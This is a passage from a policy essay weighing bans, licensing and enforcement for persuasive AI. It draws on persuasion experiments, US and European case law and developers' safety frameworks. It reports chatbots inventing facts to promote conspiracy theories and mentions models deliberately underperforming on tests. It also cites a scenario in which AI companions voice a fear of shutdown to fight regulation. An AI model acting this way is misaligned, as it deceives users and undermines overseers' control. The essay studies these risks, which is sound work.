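Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard one, though the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points between the standard version and the others. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single tailored message had roughly 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

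If a legislature required chatbots to announce that they were trying to persuade, most of the benefit would probably remain. A ban based on intent would forbid the standard version but arguably allow the one instructed to inform, even though the two changed minds by about the same amount.

The method also works, though less well, when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about six points more than a list of the known facts. Some evidence suggested that people who had talked to the AI about the Trump shooting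 were less suspicious of the official story when a second gunman appeared two months later. The Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

Humans could do some of the work of talking people out of conspiracy theories if a ban stopped AI from doing it. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that people change their minds whether or not they realise they are talking to a machine. But the humans would need to know the evidence on moon landings, vaccines, the Kennedy assassination and whatever else came up.

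Like the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, these experiments are limited because they tested the chatbots on paid volunteers. Someone who is sure that the moon landings were fake may never choose to talk to a chatbot designed to change their mind.

### A trial in mental health

Therapy also changes beliefs. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, teaches patients to question thoughts such as "I fail at everything". Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot that draws on this approach, in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6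 points on the waiting list.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it get no attention, and staff monitored Therabot's messages, which might not happen with a cheap app. Still, a ban on AI that changes beliefs would make Therabot illegal. Participants also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist, but a companion chatbot can use the same kind of bond to keep a lonely man chatting instead of going to bed.

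### Why the same ability can mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had almost the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People thought the chatbot promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one arguing against it.

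The likely explanation is that people can't check a chatbot's claims while talking to it, so an invented fact can persuade them as well as a real one. A model that can find the right fact for each listener can also make one up. A capability rule would therefore stop useful conversations along with harmful ones.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, while the one arguing for them raised it by only 4.6. Sometimes the second chatbot presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could also mislead people with true statements. For instance, a chatbot could tell someone worried about "chemtrails" that governments have experimented with changing the weather, and leave out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice.

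Developers can build in similar limits. When the researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer that wants to deceive people will not choose such limits, but a law requiring them would give up much less than a ban on persuasive models.

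### Search, tutoring, advice and shopping

Conspiracy theories are a tiny part of what a ban on changing beliefs would cover. A tutor may convince a pupil that 0.999… equals 1. A search engine may rank a hospital's page on stroke symptoms above a forum post, leading someone to call an ambulance. A legal advice chatbot may persuade a tenant that he can challenge his eviction. West, Novelli and colleagues note in *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech* that some European public broadcasters use recommender systems to show people a wider range of material, hoping to limit polarisation.

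Advertising revenue gives a rough idea of the money involved. In their annual reports for 2024, Google's owner, Alphabet, reported $264.6 billion in advertising revenue and Meta reported $160.6 billion, a total of about $425 billion. Both companies use software to predict how people will respond to adverts and to decide who sees which one, so a ban on AI that changes what people believe or do would cover nearly all of this business. A ban based on intent would cover it too, because advertisers pay to change what people buy. A ban on using AI to persuade voters for a campaign would affect only the small part that campaigns pay for.

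The $425 billion is the size of the business that a broad definition would cover, not the cost of a ban. Google could show everyone the same advert for kettles, or the kettle company could buy a poster, and people would still buy kettles. However, the figure leaves out tutoring apps, chatbot subscriptions and recommendations in online shops. It also leaves out most of what search is worth to its users, because they don't pay for it.

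### Can the United States forbid speech because it persuades?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars governments from abridging the freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a standard that few laws meet.

The Supreme Court came close to the question of a persuasion ban in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were buying pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed, and their sales representatives used the records to tailor their pitches. Vermont thought this led doctors to prescribe expensive drugs, so it barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Other people, including academic researchers, could still use the records.

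The Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Vermont law, which restricted certain speakers because their message was too effective. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The decision still stands and is a serious obstacle to any American ban aimed at persuasion itself, especially because the Vermont law concerned personal data that made a sales pitch more effective, which is also what people fear from AI.

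*Sorrell* leaves room for some restrictions, though. The sales pitches in that case were not false, and the Court pointed out that the listeners were doctors, whom it considered sophisticated and experienced. A chatbot that lies to a 13-year-old differs on both points.

### Are feeds speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards about content, as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. A law requiring politically neutral feeds would therefore be hard to defend in court.

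The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to what users do. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

California's law against "addictive feeds" for minors has become the main test of that question. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion for a federal appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) left the rules on feeds in place because NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had not shown that they were unconstitutional in enough of the situations they covered, and it couldn't argue its member companies' individual cases for them. But the court blocked a rule that let parents hide the number of likes on posts. According to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, by EPIC, a privacy group that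 supports the law, the judges found that this rule depended on the content children saw and that California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and described how their feeds work. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila denied their requests for a preliminary injunction, finding that they had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies said that their feeds conveyed a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the software only predicts what will keep someone engaged, without understanding the posts, and that the result is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. The argument that human employees had set engagement as the goal did not persuade him.

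This ruling was preliminary, and the companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to block the rules during the appeal, as reported in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

Critics think the ruling is wrong. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that a platform now has a right to remove posts but not to recommend them, and that Barrett had raised a question without answering it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy.

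It is also doubtful that feeds act as mirrors. When people switched on X's algorithm in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, they started following conservative activists. That doesn't refute Davila's legal point, because software can change people without expressing anything, just as a thermostat can make them take off a jumper. But courts may then give more protection to feeds whose owners use them to express a view than to feeds that influence people without an intended message. If a platform's owner openly arranged its feed to promote one party, *Moody* would help the owner. A ban on deliberate political persuasion through feeds would therefore face the strongest constitutional protection, although many people fear this use most.

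West and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems by treating personalised feeds as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. Commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale or serves only the speaker's economic interests. In 1989 the Supreme Court let a university restrict Tupperware parties on campus even though the hosts also talked about home economics, and West and colleagues think a feed full of adverts is a similar mixture. The comparison works well for a shopping site, but it is harder to accept for a feed in which a cousin's argument about abortion sits between two adverts, since nobody posted the argument to sell anything. The commercial label also may not be enough to save a law, because Vermont lost *Sorrell* over a restriction on marketing.

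### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. Megan Garcia brought the first important case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after her teenage son had long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined, saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster.

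*The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed Conway's decision. She had let the product-defect claims go ahead without deciding that the chatbot was a product. Her order therefore gives very little help to a legislature that wants to know whether it can ban chatbots from persuading people. The argument continues in other courts. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

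Garcia's lawyers argued that AI output isn't speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. They cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners charged people to hear him. The judges saw no need for the owners to assert Blackie's right to free speech because he could "clearly speak for himself", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

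Even if machines have no speech rights, a ban on what they write would usually affect people who do. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to argue for its candidate is using it much as it would use a leaflet, and a voter who asks the chatbot about housing policy wants to read the answer. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech and that the alternative, letting a government decide what answers AI may give, is clearly worse. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, said at a panel in Washington in September that only some of what AI systems produce is speech (NetCaucus, 2026). She also thought that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see were probably the largest danger.

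The better argument for regulation rests on the listener's interests. If the law protects a chatbot's answers because they are useful to the person reading them, there is less reason to protect answers that work by deceiving that person. American law already applies this reasoning to commercial speech and doesn't protect misleading adverts. Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated relies on a similar interest. This argument supports rules against fake reviews, hidden sponsorship and chatbots that claim to be human, but not a ban on honest persuasion, which would also harm people who want to hear the arguments.

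### Europe allows more

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the European Union and covers Britain too, applies a different test. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting the rights of others.

In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British ban on political advertising on television and radio. The ban applies year-round, not just before elections, and covers campaign groups as well as parties. Animal Defenders wanted to show an advert of a girl chained in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in her place. The body that cleared adverts for broadcast refused it because the group had political aims, although the advert had nothing to do with an election.

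The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that broadcasting was especially powerful and that, without a general rule, wealthy groups could buy their way into public debate. They also accepted that deciding case by case which groups were acceptable would cause uncertainty and litigation. The power to persuade thus helped to justify the British ban, although it had counted against Vermont's law in *Sorrell*.

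This judgment may not extend to a broad ban on AI persuasion. The British ban applied only to paid adverts on television and radio, and Animal Defenders could still use newspapers, posters and the internet, and appear on television programmes. Parliament and the British courts had also examined the ban closely. The European Court had ruled against Switzerland in 2001 and Norway in 2008 over similar bans, and it upheld the British one in 2013 by a single vote. The Grand Chamber's judgment is final, but a future court could distinguish a chatbot that answers a voter's questions from an advert that interrupts a film.

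### Which bans might survive

The table gives predictions from these cases, and an American appeal court could overturn some of them within a year.

| Form of ban | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI system that changes beliefs | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Paid campaign chatbots | Probably fails | Could survive |
| Politically slanted feeds | Probably fails | Uncertain |
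| "Manipulative" AI, without a precise definition | Vulnerable | More likely to survive if it requires serious harm |
| Personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Has survived so far | Likely to survive |
| False or secretly sponsored sales talk by AI | Likely to survive | Likely to survive |

The total ban is the option most vulnerable to legal challenge in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, it would restrict speech because it persuades people, which is not a valid reason under *Sorrell*. In Europe, the British ban survived because it had a narrow target and left plenty of other ways to speak, and a total ban would lack both features. Calling it a moratorium might help a little with European judges, who weigh how heavy a restriction is, but two years is long enough to cover a general election.

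American and European law differ most on campaign chatbots. American courts give political speech their strongest protection, so a ban would probably fail unless they decided that a campaign's chatbot isn't speaking for the campaign. A European government could compare its ban to Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, and argue that personalised conversation is now the especially powerful medium. Its case would be stronger if it banned only paid outreach and still let voters ask chatbots about politics.

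American courts are most likely to accept rules that apply regardless of what a message says. California's feed rule depends on which data a platform uses and applies equally to posts about football and abortion. Even that rule has survived only for minors, and a version for adults would be harder to defend because it couldn't rely on parental consent.

New York's list of forbidden chatbot features contains rules of both kinds. A state has a fairly good argument for forbidding a chatbot from telling a child that it is a real girl, since the claim is false and the child can't easily check it. The rule against presenting anything as the chatbot's "personal opinion" is harder to defend. A judge who thinks that chatbot output is speech would have to ask why the state allows one-sided facts but forbids an opinion that is presented as one.

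## Would limiting powerful systems to trusted governments or companies cost less?

After objecting to a total ban, Burtell and Woodside suggest that perhaps only a small set of governments or corporations, trusted to administer the technology responsibly, should have powerful AI systems. They expect that this could significantly reduce the risks of persuasion while keeping many of the systems' benefits. They spend three sentences on the proposal before turning to obstacles such as countries' distrust of each other, and they leave nearly all of the design open.

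The proposal can mean two things, and the public would lose much more under the second. A few trusted organisations might run the systems while everyone else uses them as customers, as people use banks. The doubtful teenager would keep her tutor, and the tenant facing eviction would keep his legal chatbot. Alternatively, only the trusted organisations might be allowed to use the systems, and the teenager and the tenant would both lose that help.

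The first version is close to what already exists, since a handful of companies run the strongest models and sell access to them. It would do little about persuasion by those companies, such as Grok's remarks about South Africa. The second version would take persuasive tools away from far more people, but anyone outside the trusted group would lose almost as much as under a ban.

### What legislators would have to decide

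Legislators would first have to define which systems count as powerful. A limit based on general ability would, like the capability rule, restrict tutors as well as campaign chatbots. Limiting only systems trained or instructed to change people's minds would affect fewer products, but would not cover a general assistant that became persuasive by accident.

Someone would also have to approve the users. A company has commercial reasons to approve its best customers and refuse its competitors. A minister would decide whether the opposition may use the best available tool for defeating the government. An independent commission would have less of a stake in the decision, though governments usually appoint their members.

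Limiting who can use a persuasive system isn't enough without also limiting what they can use it for. Suppose a health ministry gets a licence for a chatbot that encourages parents to vaccinate their children. The ministry could also use the chatbot to tell those parents that the minister's reforms have shortened waiting lists. A licence that names only the ministry would allow this. Restricting the licence to vaccination would prohibit it, but someone would then have to monitor whether conversations stayed on that subject.

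An inspector would need to see the health ministry's chatbot instructions and a sample of the chatbot's conversations. The inspector would also need the right to publish what they find, because reporting only to the ministry wouldn't do much if the ministry itself broke the rules.

### How restricted access works now

AI developers have already faced these decisions for cybersecurity and biology. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences first. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws,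 and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The latest public and restricted versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety. Because Anthropic restricts certain functions and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone, the public loses fairly little.

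OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but kept its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The testers included the US government, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group, so outsiders can't judge whether all of them are responsible.

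At the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It first gave the model to vetted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026).

The US government has also decided who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. According to DW, the government lifted the controls about three weeks later, and OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order sorted people by citizenship,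 which is a poor guide to how responsibly they would use a model. American users also lost access, so a poorly designed restriction can be as disruptive as a ban while it lasts.

### Why cybersecurity is an easier case

All of these restrictions concern cyberattacks, biology or national security. Cybersecurity suits restricted access for reasons that mostly don't apply to persuasion.

A request to attack a power station's computers usually looks different from a request for a recipe, so a public model can refuse one and answer the other, though OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. Requests involving persuasion would be much harder to sort, because a voter's question about housing policy looks the same whether the answer will inform her or steer her.

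Cybersecurity also has a recognised profession of defenders whom a company can vet, but persuasion has no equivalent group. Charities, advertisers, political parties and health ministries all want to persuade people, and none has an obvious claim to do so on everyone else's behalf.

Restricted access to a hacking tool can also be temporary, because the tool is less dangerous to release once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. Anthropic went from a closed programme to a public model in less than three months, partly because it had built new safeguards. Nobody can fix voters' susceptibility to persuasion in the same way, though training in critical thinking might help a little. A restriction on persuasive systems would therefore have no natural end, and a moratorium could easily become a permanent licensing system.

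### Do the developers' frameworks cover persuasion?

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. The choice of abilities can determine which models they hold back. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release because of its cybersecurity rating.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also not among the possible severe risks that OpenAI named as not yet meeting its criteria for tracking, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. The company said it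 would handle persuasion by limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating misuse, and applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025).

The second version still appears to be current. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but the announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security and doesn't mention persuasion. Under the second version, a model could be far more persuasive than any human without reaching a level that would limit its release.

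There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to give up a possible limit on access and rely on limits on use, because limits on use target campaigns without restricting tutors. But those limits mainly restrain OpenAI's customers, and the company can change them when it likes.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework as a Critical Capability Level, a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The level applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. When Axios asked what Google was doing about this danger, a representative said that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk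 of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). These tests include studies with human participants, such as the one by Akbulut and colleagues.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the current edition, came out in April 2026 and still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. It was the first update published without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Google still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and measures the added risk against a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach the level even if rival chatbots were just as persuasive.

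The level has two gaps that matter for the persuasion people fear. First, the framework concerns harmful outcomes, according to Google's report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Covert steering that bypassed people's judgement but had no severe result would not count, although El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, consider it a harm in itself. Second, the framework makes Google responsible for protecting the models. Version 3.1 recommends stronger security against outside groups and insiders for models that reach the level. That would make a manipulative model harder to steal, but it wouldn't restrain Google, whose Gemini models write advertising copy for its customers.

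Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, roughly twice as many as on cybersecurity. But its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the people who received early access were cyber defenders. So Google measures manipulation in some detail, but there is no sign yet that it limits access to a model because of that risk.

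The public has had persuasive models for some time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in tests from August 2025, four widely available models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, almost always tried to persuade when asked to do so on controversial and conspiratorial topics. They tried less often on plainly harmful ones. The paper also found that GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini models got worse. Restricting only the newest and strongest systems would leave many persuasive models unrestricted.

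### The trusted organisations are persuaders too

Governments and large companies would be the most likely licence holders, and they already do much of the world's persuasion. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes guesses that the world spends tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, but doubts that any estimate is reliable. Barnes also cites an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts to improve opinion of the Communist Party, and lists the United States and Britain among the countries that run covert disinformation operations. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

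Limiting powerful systems to trusted governments or companies can increase those organisations' influence even if it reduces the total amount of persuasion. Suppose a country has a million voters, split evenly between the governing party and the opposition, and each party has a chatbot that wins over 20,000 of the other's supporters. The election is still a tie, although 40,000 people have changed their minds. If only the governing party has a licence to use its chatbot, half as many people change their minds, but that party wins by 520,000 votes to 480,000.

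An open market isn't equal either. Burtell and Woodside note that if campaigns can buy AI persuasion from a commercial provider, they might need only money. If the opposition in the example could afford only enough conversations to win over 5,000 people, it would lose by 515,000 votes to 485,000 without any restriction. Giving the governing party an exclusive licence would then increase its lead from 30,000 votes to 40,000. The harm a licence does therefore depends on how unequal the parties already were.

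Burtell and Woodside's own warnings count against their proposal. They expect that if regulation removed commercial tools, persuasion campaigns would have to build their own, which would make AI experts more valuable to them. They write that power may shift towards states or criminals if the law bars companies from certain kinds of persuasive AI. They also warn that if machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs might depend on the very small group of people who administer those machines. Restricted access would create such a group, though Burtell and Woodside don't make that connection.

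In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states play technology companies off against each other until the companies research how AI companions can persuade people of approved views. Schools use AI tutors designed to instil an ideology. Researchers spend years studying which tactics work, helped by software that predicts from conversations who is likely to join a protest. Eventually, people's beliefs depend more on who has the power to promote them than on the quality of the arguments. Such a government could be very stable, because few of its citizens would want to replace it.

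A small precedent came in 2017, when companies took two Chinese chatbots offline, including Xiaoice, and changed them so that they would stop criticising the Communist Party. But Barnes's scenarios are guesses, and none starts with a licensing system, so they show what concentrated control could do but not how likely licensing is to lead to it. In the central scenario, authoritarian states find it hard to get companies to do this research but still gain significantly more control over their populations.

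Democracies could have a milder version of the problem. In two of Barnes's scenarios, Western governments require AI assistants to pass on official guidance about elections, trustworthy sources and controversial political events. Telling people where to vote is useful, but any government would be tempted to abuse guidance on which newspapers to trust. Such guidance would also be easier to impose if only five organisations ran the assistants.

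Regulation doesn't always concentrate power. A pause that applied equally to all the leading AI developers would let smaller ones catch up, while a pause that applied to only half of them would let the other half pull ahead. The rules for approving users matter too. Political parties will fight to control a panel that can refuse any use it considers inappropriate. They have less to fight over if the panel can refuse only on narrow, published safety grounds and applicants can appeal. Restricted access is still at a disadvantage on this count, because a licence is valuable only when other people don't have one.

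### Inspectors, rivals and limits on use

Supporters of restricted access can reply that inspectors could watch the licence holders. Inspection would be more practical with ten operators than with thousands of campaigns and companies. Google's report on Argon already has a section on independent testing for harmful manipulation. But testing a model before release mainly shows what it can do, and the worry is how its owner will use it later. To check that, inspectors would need the owner's instructions and records, or the repeated test prompts that Velez and colleagues suggest. A democratic government might open its health ministry's chatbot to inspectors, but probably not the systems its intelligence services use.

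The reasons for trusting an organisation can also go out of date. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. That same month, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described Google's plan to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, and fears that the team would lose independence. Neither report proves that the company has become less responsible. But a regulator that had licensed a company because of its good safety team would need to know whether the team still existed, and the public accounts of OpenAI's team conflict.

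Another reply is to license several rivals. If both parties in the example had licences, the election would be a tie again, and each party would have a reason to expose the other's tricks. Rivals offer less protection where their interests agree. Barnes imagines companies fighting regulation by having AI companions express to users a fear of being modified or shut down. Every licensed company would share an interest in avoiding regulation, even while competing for customers. Established parties might likewise agree that a new party doesn't need a licence.

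Limits on use are probably the best of the three replies. A licence could let a party's chatbot answer voters' questions but forbid it to pose as a neutral adviser or contact people who hadn't asked to hear from it. That would reduce the advantage of having a licence, and so the concentration of power. But it would bring back the problem of definition, because somebody would have to say what counts as neutral advice. If the limits work, lawmakers could also apply them to everyone without a licensing system.

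Licensing gives regulators an operator they can identify, who keeps records and has something to lose. That may be worth the trouble for a small class of systems, such as models that a developer has deliberately trained to change people's minds. Researchers and health services could apply to use them, and pupils and tenants would hardly notice. Licensing general-purpose models because they happen to be persuasive would do more harm than good. The public would lose most of what it would lose under a ban, and the organisations that already have the most influence would keep the tools.

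### Four options compared

In the table, a technique ban applies to everyone, including governments, and "no new rule" leaves existing laws in place, such as those against misleading adverts. A broad ban concentrates power mainly through its exceptions, since a government that forbids AI persuasion may well exempt its own security services. Having no new rule also requires people to trust companies' own policies.

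| Option | Uses lost | Persuasion left over | Concentration of power | Dependence on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | Very many, including tutoring and search | Persuasion by humans, criminals and any exempt state bodies | Low if it binds everyone, high if governments exempt themselves | Moderate, because officials decide on exemptions |
| Technique ban | Few, if the definition is precise | A lot, including one-sided argument from accurate facts | Little change | Moderate, because regulators and courts interpret the definition |
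| Restricted access | Few if only specialised persuasion systems need a licence, many if general models do | Whatever licence holders may do, plus persuasion by unrestricted systems | Highest of the four, unless rivals hold licences and strict limits apply to their use | Highest of the four, because the public relies on both the holders and whoever chose them |
| No new rule | None | Nearly all of it | Already considerable, and favours those with money, data or a large platform | High, because companies can change their own policies |

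## Could a ban or a restriction be enforced?

A ban or a licensing system works only if officials can catch the people who break it. Breaking either could pay well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an AI model and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. An organisation that broke a ban would have that advantage over rivals that obeyed it.

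### Small models can persuade too

If only the largest AI models were persuasive, a government could watch the few companies that make them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how much a model's size affects its persuasiveness. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

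Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured a model's size by compute, the number of calculations used in its initial training on large amounts of text. They also varied the model's instructions and its post-training, which is any further training or adjustment after that initial stage.

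| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much compute | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, at the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Training on successful conversations (open-weight models) | 0.3, not significant |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
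| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

A routine update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness by slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Post-training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalisation, which many people fear most, never added more than one percentage point.

The researchers also used AI to check 466,769 factual claims that the models made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were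 inaccurate.

The falsehoods were probably a side effect. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than their accuracy did. Inspectors could check compliance with a law requiring accuracy, but such a law might therefore not make these systems much less persuasive.

The most important result for enforcement is that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. It moved opinion by about 9 points that way, up from about 6 before persuasion training. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) said in a press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, that "very small, widely-available models" can be made as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

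This is a little too strong, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's own service on 56,283 conversations. At each turn it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. The small model therefore relied partly on a large model, and OpenAI could have cut off access to that large model. An open-weight model might choose replies equally well, but someone would have to test that. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the small model, at 11.8 points.

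In a newer experiment without such a helper to choose the text, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read political texts, most of them written by AI. Training an open model with 8 billion parameters on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations over an earlier version. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other research, so the experiment is poor evidence that small models beat large ones. But it suggests that a team without a very large model can make a small one more persuasive.

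Copying good examples helped in the second team's experiment but made no significant difference in the first team's, so a law that banned one training method might ban the wrong one.

### What a rule for the largest models would miss

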